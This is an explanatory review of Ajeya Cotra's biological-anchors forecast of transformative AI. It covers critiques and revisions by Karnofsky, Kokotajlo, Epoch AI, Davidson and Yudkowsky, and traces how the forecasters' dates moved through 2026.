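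For 2036, he thought the model somewhat understated the chances, because profitable AI could attract investment that made algorithms and hardware improve faster, which would make AI more profitable still. But every argument he had heard for TAI by 2036 depended on several uncertain things going right. If long-horizon training turned out to be necessary, there would hardly be enough compute by then. Fifteen years might also be too short to assemble the data and environments.

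The model mainly supports the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges. Cotra's calculation gives no reason to reject a 95% chance by 2060, since an upper bound on the date doesn't rule out any earlier date. Karnofsky rejected such figures because TAI did not feel close and he considered more than 75% too confident for an event 40 years away. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he accepted that the report gives no reason to change their mind to someone who expects TAI soon on grounds unrelated to biological anchors.

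He also lowered his probability to account for the burden of proof. On most topics, he gives an event a 60 to 65% probability if he would be "mildly surprised" for it not to happen. He would be at least mildly surprised if TAI did not arrive by 2060, but he lowered his figure to 50% because he thought so large a claim needed more support. He described the burden as significant but not overwhelming, and chose the size of the reduction by judgement.

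Interpolating between Cotra's 50% for 2052 and 60% for 2064 puts F at about 57% in 2060. If that were a firm minimum, anyone who accepted it would have to assign a probability at least that high. Karnofsky's figure is slightly above 57% before the discount and below it afterward. For 2100, his two-thirds is also below the model's 78%. He therefore used the calculation as strong evidence against very low probabilities, but did not treat its output as a minimum.

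### A trillion times more compute

Karnofsky pointed readers to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* for the intuition about abundant compute. Kokotajlo imagines that the developers of 2020 had 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times as much, but only the algorithms and ideas they already had. He asks what they could build with it, and how likely it is that the result would be transformative.

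His candidates include a vastly larger language model, a game-playing agent like AlphaStar trained on a huge variety of games, a simulation of evolution and a detailed simulation of a brain. Only one has to work, so someone who thinks a trillionfold increase would not be enough has to believe that all of them would fail, along with any others researchers might think of.

The thought experiment separates the question of how much compute is enough from forecasts of prices and budgets. A run a trillion times the size of AlphaStar's would take 10³⁵ FLOP, between Cotra's medians for the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. Given the trends in the worked example and the medium-horizon schedule for algorithms, a project could afford the equivalent of such a run in about 2048, when F is about 42%. Someone who is 80% confident that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough should therefore put the chance of affordable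 compute by 2048 at about 80%, almost twice Cotra's figure.

Researchers in the scenario would suddenly have all this compute but lack suitable datasets and environments, whereas the real, gradual increase to 2048 gives them decades to prepare. But part of the real increase comes from better algorithms, which may help less with TAI than with existing tasks.

### A bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI later derived a bound on compute without using biology. Its Direct Approach starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The central version is

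L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Here L is the average prediction error per token (not the lag), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms measure how far the model's error exceeds E. As they shrink, a judge has to read more of the model's output to distinguish it from human writing.

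Epoch AI reasoned that a model could probably do transformative work if experts could not distinguish its scientific papers from real ones. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Because Epoch AI was unsure how long the model's text has to pass as human, it gave 80% probability to a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It also assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a statistically ideal judge to tell the difference. That number came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI considered it perhaps the most subjective input.

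For example, the middle of the range is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge, or 400 for an ideal one. If the ideal judge needs all 400 tokens to go from even odds to 90% certainty, the last two terms of the formula must add up to about 0.0055. The training run that achieves this with the least compute has roughly 10¹⁵ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁸ training tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, it takes about 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium-horizon anchor.

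Epoch AI calls such a result a soft upper bound because developers might find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. If models that predict text one token at a time remained dominant, Epoch AI expected the bound to exceed the compute actually required by no more than a few orders of magnitude.

The bound also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the range of the data used to fit it. The largest run of 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, a billionth of the total in the example. The law comes from internet text and might not apply equally well to scientific writing. The example would also need more than 600,000 times the 3.2 trillion tokens of public text in the estimate mentioned earlier, so affording the compute would be far from enough. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, an overview of forecasts, traces both Cotra's model and the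 Direct Approach to the scaling hypothesis, the view that models keep becoming more capable as developers add compute and data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two methods with separate assumptions would be.

To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, shrinking each value's distance from that point on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of what it was. In the example, 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 3 × 10³¹, nearly 400 times less. Because of this adjustment, the model's dates for TAI are no longer upper bounds. With Epoch AI's own forecasts of algorithms, spending and hardware, it gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029.

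### Evolution as the outermost bound

The evolution anchor is the largest amount of compute in Cotra's framework. Its appeal is that evolution has already produced human intelligence without a designer. If developers could repeat the whole process, they might succeed without understanding how intelligence works.

Cotra's estimate multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems perform each second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a worm with about 7,500 neural connections, and assumes that it performs 10⁴ FLOP a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. Today's human brains together add only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second.

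She had reasons to lower the estimate. Natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and developers could use a less noisy test of intelligence than survival. She left the median at 10⁴¹ partly to offset possible omissions, such as the cells that preceded neurons and the compute needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. She called this an "easy fudge", and she had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other.

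Other published figures are higher, mostly because they count different things. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected several of these figures during a mentoring programme in 2023 and added two of their own.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Computation in all nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy from the Sun, at the efficiency of the human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
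| Energy from the Sun, at the efficiency of the human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy from the Sun, at the physical limit of efficiency (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's estimate, with an allowance for luck (Ege Erdil) | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every molecule on Earth (a blogger called meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ |

Erdil's figure of 10⁴⁵ is an estimated ceiling on the computation that the available energy could have powered, whether or not any of it took place in a brain, so it does not correct Cotra's arithmetic. A figure of 10⁴³ requires only different inputs to Cotra's formula. If there were 10²² animals at a time, the top of the range she cites for nematodes, and each performed 10⁵ FLOP a second, the total would be 10⁴³. That is well within the spread of her distribution, which covers many orders of magnitude.

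The allowance for luck reflects a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually quick. Repeated attempts with the same resources could fail many times before one produced anything like a human. Erdil's allowance raises the compute requirement by a factor of up to a million.

Ahuja and Schmidt's two estimates are lower than Cotra's, but they are a weak reason to reduce the bound. If a brain uses 20 watts to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP takes about 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun delivers to Earth in roughly two centuries. At the same efficiency, all the sunlight over 10¹⁶ seconds would support about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Even Erdil's figure is below that, although no brain can exceed the physical limit. So all three estimates must either include only a tiny share of the sunlight or contain an error.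 Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked it fully.

### The cost of an environment

Cotra's total includes only the computation done by animals' neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a simulation of evolution would also have to compute the environment those neurons respond to. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, needed a simulated board as well as a model. Sempere thought the missing computation could add many orders of magnitude, depending on how detailed the environment had to be.

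His examples show how wide the range is. The video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, and a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather prediction performs about 6 × 10¹⁶. Running either for 10¹⁶ seconds would take less than a hundred-millionth of 10⁴¹ FLOP. But one *Minecraft* world could not hold 10²¹ animals. If each animal's surroundings needed as much computation as *Minecraft*, the environment would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the neurons would hardly affect the total.

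The simulation needs much less compute if animals share their surroundings. Using as much compute for the environment as for the neurons would only double the total, and would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That could support fairly detailed physics, and a developer could reduce the compute further by using a smaller planet or simulating empty areas coarsely. It is unknown whether intelligence would evolve in such a simulation.

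Cotra had considered elsewhere in her report how much computation environments need. For models that work with text, code or images, the environment needs almost none compared with the model. In video games, the game engine and the agent used roughly similar amounts, and she thought it unlikely that the computation for environments would need to grow faster than the computation for agents. She thought the model would probably account for most of the computation even in a rich simulated world, but she was not confident. Her reply works better for the neural network anchors, which resemble existing training, than for a literal repeat of evolution.

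Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate the missing compute. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that might produce intelligence and another five on how much compute present-day simulations use, then gave up. They also noticed that choosing a smaller, simpler world means guessing what evolution needed, so the anchor loses the advantage of describing something that happened.

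Cotra's allowance for better algorithms causes a similar problem. Karnofsky wrote that by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history combined. In Cotra's model, a project in 2100 can buy about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, 500,000 times less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP in the evolution anchor. The anchor comes almost within reach only because the model assumes that better methods reduce the requirement 100,000-fold. A developer who used those methods would no longer be repeating evolution, so evolution's success would not guarantee theirs. Better learning algorithms also might not reduce the computation needed to simulate physics.

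The size of the evolution anchor makes little difference to Cotra's overall forecast. The anchor has a weight of 10%, and less than half of its distribution is affordable even in 2100. If none of it were affordable, F in 2100 would fall by less than five percentage points, and the median would move back by at most about six years. Sempere suggested a change of about 0.1% for readers who had paid little attention to this anchor, and up to about 10% for those who had relied on it heavily.

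### Whether the search would find anything

Repeating evolution also requires a set of possible designs to search. In *a review of the bio anchors report* (April 2022), Jennifer Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify a set that contains a generally intelligent design and is also small enough to search efficiently. Too narrow a set may exclude whatever makes brains work, while the search may never find it in a set that is too broad. Natural evolution had DNA and the chemistry of growing bodies, for which researchers would have to build a substitute.

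Ahuja and Schmidt list two further requirements from Lin's review: a complex environment, and simulated bodies that connect each brain to it through senses and movement. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the simulation technology to hold up progress, but thought running the simulation could take a large share of the total compute. The search space is a more basic problem, because extra compute does not help if the space does not contain the right design.

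A commenter on the review accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely, given the history of AI progress and what people know about the brain. They gave at most a 5% chance that brains depend on a design that such a search could not reach, and took Cotra's figure to be about 10% and Lin's about 50%. The commenter attributed the disagreement to different intuitions and did not know how to settle it.

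Another reply, which does not depend on evolution, is that developers need not find a brain-like design by blind search if existing architectures can become transformative with enough training. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's forecast, considered evolutionary search so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight to 3%. He expected someone to succeed with a method that needs less compute long before anyone could afford to repeat evolution. But this reply holds only if present methods or their successors will work, and the evolution anchor was meant to persuade people who doubt that.

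Lin's objection can change the forecast much more than the compute needed for the environment does, because it affects the probability that any of the anchors is enough. If a reader raises the probability that none is enough from 10% to 50% and shrinks the six weights in proportion, F is about 28% in 2052 and 43% in 2100. The calculation then gives no upper bound on the median within this century, but it still supports a substantial minimum probability of TAI by 2100.

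## The reading as a central estimate of arrival

Cotra thought that cheaper routes made her probabilities too low, but she did not raise them. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that for the time being it was most reasonable to read them as "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed". She considered them neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. On this reading, TAI has roughly an even chance of arriving by 2052, even though the model calculates only when the compute becomes affordable.

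### Errors in both directions

Cotra starts from the affordability curve, which is too late as a forecast of arrival because it leaves out cheaper routes to TAI. These include new kinds of AI that draw little on current machine learning, as well as a gradual transition in which many narrower technologies together transform the economy. She argued that a median based on a single path could be useful even if TAI arrived in one of these other ways.

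The curve is too early because data, training environments and safety testing may not be ready when the compute is. The burden of proof is another reason for lower probabilities. Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tend to adjust for it, though he adjusts more than she does.

With errors in both directions, Cotra found it "fairly unclear" whether her probabilities were too low overall, so she left them unchanged. She admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations", which a more careful analysis would treat separately.

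There is a good case for reading the forecast as a central estimate of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. A forecaster who can't tell which way an estimate is wrong has no reason to move it. If the errors from outside the model are smaller than the uncertainty inside it, as Cotra expected, much of the forecast would hold even if those errors didn't cancel out well. She also told Filan that opinion about timelines had split artificially into two camps. One expected human-level AI any day, because computers as powerful as the brain had become cheap. The other thought deep learning could never get there and put human-level AI perhaps 70 years away. The report gave reasons for a distribution with a single peak between those dates, since TAI could cost far more than running one brain-sized computer and still be affordable within a few decades.

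Cotra used the figures this way herself. In her 2022 update, she wrote that the report's results had been close to her all-things-considered probabilities in 2020, and that other ways of thinking about timelines had given her little reason to depart from them. She added that her views had moved around a lot, and that she would have given noticeably different numbers on a different day or if someone had framed the question differently.

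### What the balance requires

Cotra did not estimate the size of either error, but we can calculate which sizes would cancel. Suppose the big model path has a fixed lag and other routes succeed or fail independently of it. The median then stays at 2052 only if the other routes' chance of producing TAI by that year is about 16% for a five-year lag, about 27% for a ten-year lag, or about 36% for a 15-year lag. Someone who expects a short lag and thinks a cheaper route has an even chance of producing TAI by mid-century should therefore put the median well before 2052.

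The technical advisers who thought the probabilities too low disagreed with Cotra partly about the weights on the anchors. With the trends in the worked example, affordable compute reaches the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2037, when almost all of the long-horizon anchor's distribution is still above it. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the long horizon to the short one raises F in that year from about 22% to about 27%. The advisers also disagreed with her about how much the cheaper routes matter, which changing the weights would not settle.

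The burden of proof is harder to balance against the other corrections because, unlike a shortage of data, it would not delay TAI. It only lowers a forecaster's confidence in the argument, and forecasters largely choose how much weight to give it. Karnofsky applied a larger discount than Cotra to much the same evidence and had a median near 2060.

General lessons about forecasting don't settle the size of the correction either. In a public question session in February 2021, Ajeya Cotra said that the difficulty of predicting the future is a reason to spread probability more widely, which raises the probability of TAI in the next few years. But predictions that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad track record, which is a reason to lower it. Aryeh Englander, one of the participants, suggested accounting for both by spreading the probability out and putting more of it on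 later dates. Cotra replied that she had considered this when she chose the width and centre of her distributions, and that she often made them wider than felt reasonable. Englander still worried that forecasters study the factors they can see and neglect the ones they can't.

### One median, different tails

Even if the errors cancel at the median, they may not cancel in other years. The table below shows three forecasts that all reach 50% in 2052.

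| Forecast of arrival | By 2036 | By 2052 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's curve, unadjusted | 20% | 50% | 66% |
| Slow start | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| Early surprise | 32% | 50% | 59% |

In the slow start forecast, missing data and environments delay the big model path by ten years. From 2030, the chance that one of the other routes has succeeded grows by 1.25 percentage points a year. In the early surprise forecast, other routes have a 20% chance of producing TAI by 2036 and no further chance after that. The big model path is not delayed, but its probability is a quarter lower in every year because the forecaster doubts that the anchors cover enough compute. Both forecasts treat the other routes as independent of the big model path.

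Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high near 2025 and too low near 2075, a view closest to the slow start. If she was right, the curve can be a good estimate of the median arrival date but a poor estimate of the chances for the next 15 years or for the last quarter of the century. In 2020 she put the probability of arrival by 2036 at about 15%, somewhat below the 20% interpolated from the curve.

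The difference matters because people base decisions on different parts of the curve. For Open Philanthropy, a 32% chance of TAI by 2036 would be a strong reason to fund work that pays off quickly, while a 10% chance only just meets its threshold. Cotra told Filan that if there had been no plausible case for TAI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have cared much more about investments that pay off slowly, such as work with high school students.

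### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her own median for the arrival of TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was the lower bar for TAI, which AI could now meet by automating most AI research. To show why that might be enough, she gave a simplified example in which human researchers would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, but only one year if they had AI developers that made the field progress ten times as fast.

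The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Training for that seemed to require a lot of compute, because each example might last as long as a person takes to learn a new skill. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that such training required less compute than before, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems needed it. They could work on AI research with methods close to those they had trained on, and later systems could learn more efficiently.

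She therefore gave significant weight to the new possibility that TAI would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly brain size. A language model gets feedback about once per subjective second, while the short-horizon anchor had assumed feedback every 32 seconds or so on average. For a model of the same size with the same number of examples, this cuts the compute by a factor of about 30.

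She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. In the worked example, where affordable compute quadruples every 2.5 years, correcting this moves the crossing from 2045 to about 2041. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, but she had already assumed it would, so this raised her confidence only modestly. She also expected profitable AI to attract more research, and AI to do some of that research.

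The hardware correction changes the model's output, the lower bar changes the event Cotra was forecasting, and the expected growth in research departs from the model's business-as-usual assumption. Her new median was a personal forecast that drew on the model, and she expected her numbers to remain volatile.

In 2022 DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model first, so she took the finding as a reason to expect TAI to need more data and therefore more compute. A commenter objected that the old recipe still worked, so finding a better one could only bring TAI closer. The effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed: the compute requirement rises if TAI needs a model of a certain size, trained in the most efficient way, but falls if TAI needs a certain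 level of performance. The commenter thought that biological anchors should be no more than a loose starting point, and that the longer forecast made sense only for someone who relied mainly on them.

Other commenters examined the shape of the new forecast, which rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. This implied that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, it had only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Cotra replied that a few years of high probability followed by a longer period of lower probability was not necessarily a bad sign, because growth in spending was unsustainable without TAI and would have to slow at some point. One commenter agreed that it would slow, but thought that uncertainty about when should make the curve smoother. Cotra had chosen the probabilities for particular years by judgement, so they did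 not have to fit together like points on a calculated curve.

Cotra also described opposing pressures on her judgement. She had an incentive to revise her forecast too little, because a large change would make people doubt how reasonable the earlier one had been. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

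### Adding AI's effect on research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model calculates how AI would speed up its own development, one of the effects that Cotra had left to judgement. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson estimated the compute needed for advanced AI by Cotra's method and added this effect. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows. Research then moves faster, which improves algorithms and chips and makes effective compute grow faster still.

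The worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that from 2035 AI doubles the speed at which algorithms and chips improve, while budgets grow as before. Affordable compute then reaches the medium-horizon requirement in about 2042 instead of 2045. The gain is limited because Cotra's model allows only a thousandfold improvement in algorithms for this anchor. Without that limit, affordable compute would reach the requirement in about 2040. The speed-up in Davidson's model grows as AI automates more tasks, so it can have a larger effect.

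According to Astral Codex Ten, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043, slightly less than in Epoch AI's summary of the same model. A single omission from Cotra's calculation therefore shifted the median by ten years or more. For 2052 to remain a good central estimate, the omitted delays and discounts would have to offset that shift, yet Cotra expected the remaining work to take only a few years once the compute was available. This suggests that her errors did not cancel and that her median was probably too late, even with the trends she assumed in 2020. A long delay from regulation or a shortage of data could still offset the omission.

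Later evidence has made AI's effect on research look stronger. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a strong shift towards shorter timelines after METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated the developer Anthropic. AI was already speeding up research there much more than Davidson had expected, and the effect was also growing faster than expected.

### Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet

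Daniel Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework and changed its inputs. He later recalled setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought most accurate and getting a median of about 2030. In the 2021 question session, he told Cotra that when people asked for his timelines, he said they were like hers, "except...". He gave his median as about 2032, which he said moved a little with recent news and how he felt.

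His main change was to lower the estimate of the compute that TAI would have required in 2020. He also suspected that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected. On her trends, a project in 2030 can buy about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the requirement halves every two years, a median date of 2030 implies a median requirement of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is about 150,000 times less than on the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed, the 2020 requirement could be higher for the same median date.

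Kokotajlo agreed in principle with Cotra's reduction in the probability of low compute requirements, though he thought it should be smaller. But he judged that three reasons to raise the probability mostly offset the reduction: deep learning had been surprisingly successful, large companies were investing heavily, and some experts thought they were close to human-level AI. Like Cotra, he balanced considerations whose sizes he could not measure, but he put more probability on early dates than she did.

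When asked what it would mean if TAI arrived as early as 2025, Cotra said which of her inputs would have been wrong. In that case, a model with about ten trillion parameters would probably have been large enough, and feedback after roughly every token would probably have been enough to train it. She would also have put too much weight on AI's low revenue and on how smoothly its economic value had been growing.

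Yudkowsky later asked Kokotajlo why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that he had started from his intuition and chosen the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that he remembered it the other way round, and that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition was still central to his forecasts.

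### Cotra's dates in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 Cotra expected very capable AI about two decades earlier than the report's median. She told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they could do remotely from a computer. This milestone is more demanding than the 2020 report's virtual worker, so her newer forecast implies that TAI in the original sense would probably arrive by then.

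In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top experts in every domain by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at more than three-quarters of its previous speed.

Less than two months later, her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. In January she had expected that by December the best AI agents would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released in February already did so on tasks of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. She kept the chance that AI research would be fully automated that year at about 10%, and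 thought it much more likely within three or five years. But she no longer knew of any solid trend that could rule out full automation in the near term.

In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, and Cotra estimated how much it must be helping researchers. Training compute also drives progress, so doubling the overall pace through better software requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she put the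 current gain in labour productivity at perhaps tenfold. She wrote that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration implied superintelligence within a year, but she did not present that as her own median.

These dates refer to different milestones, so none is a direct revision of 2052. Another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence warned that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining. That could turn three years into nine, but it does not explain the gap between the early 2030s and 2052, especially since the newer forecasts set a higher bar.

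### A model's output and a forecaster's judgement

A model gives the probabilities that follow from its structure and inputs. An all-things-considered forecast also allows for the chance that the structure is wrong, for factors the model leaves out, and for other kinds of evidence. The two can differ by years even when the same person produces both. In April 2025, two versions of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers. One of the forecasters who worked on the model chose 2030 as an all-things-considered median, because the model might be confused or incomplete and because other methods generally pointed to later dates.

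Kokotajlo wanted to keep such corrections inside the model where possible. He thought it was a mistake to average a date from Cotra's framework with one from another source, such as trends in economic growth. If data are the bottleneck, a forecaster can raise the compute requirement and replace the trend for algorithms with one for data collection. The forecaster can then adjust the result up or down for any remaining factors. Kokotajlo likened Cotra's framework to climate scientists' models, whereas Karnofsky had contrasted the two.

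Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, published their model results separately from their own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were predicting when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Growth in the productivity gains that researchers reported gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only runs that matched the acceleration at Anthropic. After weighing these results, they all thought the milestone would probably come in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed development. They also discussed what might be wrong with the model, because even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive in the group, had given a chance of less than 4%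 to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report.

Cotra's 2020 report used one set of probabilities for both purposes and didn't give separate values for the scarcity of data and the promise of cheaper routes. A reader who expects data to be scarcer than she did, or cheaper routes to be more promising, therefore can't replace her estimate of either.

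## The view that the calculation says nothing about the date

Karnofsky used Cotra's calculation to limit which probabilities he took seriously, and Cotra used it as a rough central estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought readers should not use it at all. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is written as invented conversations with earlier forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. He argues that the first successful design will use compute very differently from the models Cotra imagined, so her figures for parameters, training examples and computation per second may not describe it. In that case, widening the error bars doesn't help, because the estimate is for a different kind of system. Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than TAI, but this hardly affects his argument.

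### What a forecaster would have to know

In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival date depends on the hardware available in each year, on how much people know about building AI, and on how much hardware AI needs at each level of knowledge. Let H(y) be the available hardware, K(y) the state of knowledge, and r(K) the compute that AGI requires when knowledge is at level K. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

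H(y) ≥ r(K(y)).

Forecasters can extrapolate H from decades of price data. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can measure K or knows what r looks like. The requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, and the supply of hardware rises, so the two should cross at some point. This supports a forecast that AGI will arrive eventually, but it doesn't give a date.

He illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Someone who assumes that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest living person has an IQ of 190 would calculate that the danger begins in 15 years. Even if the law were exactly right, that date would be worthless, because the 200 is a guess.

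Cotra's model contains all three quantities. The anchors give the requirement in 2020, and the halving times specify how fast knowledge reduces it. The dispute is over whether facts about brains and evolution are evidence about r.

### Moravec's forecast as a precedent

Yudkowsky's main precedent is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, based on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

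Someone who accepts Cotra's framework can easily explain why Moravec's forecast failed: he counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky answers that this is obvious only in hindsight. In 1988, programmers wrote chess programs rather than training them, and researchers could not train networks more than a few layers deep. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models because nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into better results.

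A computer with Moravec's speed performs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in a year. Cotra's median requirement on the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 14 orders of magnitude more. About three of the 14 come from her higher figure for the model's speed, and the other 11 from training. If one change of method can alter the estimate that much, a forecaster in 2020 should hesitate to assume that the next change will fit within a steady halving of the requirement every two or three years.

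Several commenters thought that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, traced the 2010 date to Moravec's prediction that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the required speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect transformative effects somewhere between those years. Another commenter pointed to a passage in *Mind Children* about human equivalence in 40 years, which would mean 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised the argument between 1988 and a later book, but the 40-year passage is in the 1988 book. If Moravec meant 2028, the forecast may turn out to be quite accurate, and Yudkowsky loses his clearest example of a failed date, though it would still show a forecaster leaving out the largest part of the cost.

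### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips plainly use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about it.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that a forecast based on power would interest him if AI improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and began to succeed at vision and speech as its power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought that computation was related to AI performance in this way. He also saw more reason to expect researchers to match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

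Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the dispute offered another analogy. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. With the right choice of growth rates, the projected date is 2052. The scientist has measured size, but the real obstacle is ignorance of rockets. The analogy is imperfect because computation can replace some understanding, whereas a ship's size cannot replace a rocket. A developer with no idea how to design a mind could in principle search blindly through a huge number of designs. This objection to the analogy is weaker for realistic budgets, where blind search is far too expensive.

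The disagreement comes down to how well anyone can convert a biological quantity into a training requirement. Write the requirement as

R = c × B,

where B is the biological quantity and c is the conversion factor. Suppose that someone's uncertainty about B has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, their uncertainty about c has a standard deviation of one, and the two are independent. Learning B exactly reduces the standard deviation of R from about 3.2 orders of magnitude to 1. If the uncertainty about c is seven orders of magnitude instead, learning B only reduces the total from 7.6 to 7. Yudkowsky's position resembles the case with a very uncertain c. A commenter on his essay thought that researchers could narrow c by checking how much compute past and present systems needed to match people at various tasks.

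Cotra's evidence about c included comparisons between evolved and engineered systems. Astral Codex Ten found these among the most persuasive parts of the case, because nature usually outperformed human designs by only a few orders of magnitude. But the individual comparisons spanned five orders of magnitude, and some had shifted greatly within a few decades, as solar panels improved. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* is milder than Yudkowsky, calling the report the most useful on the subject so far but doubting that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

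### Old methods with more compute

A steady halving of the compute requirement also implies that older methods should match newer ones when given enough extra compute. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Yudkowsky calculated that, at Cotra's rate of improvement, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 without the Transformer or any later technique by using about twice the compute. Using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, they should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level. He found this implausible, since deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

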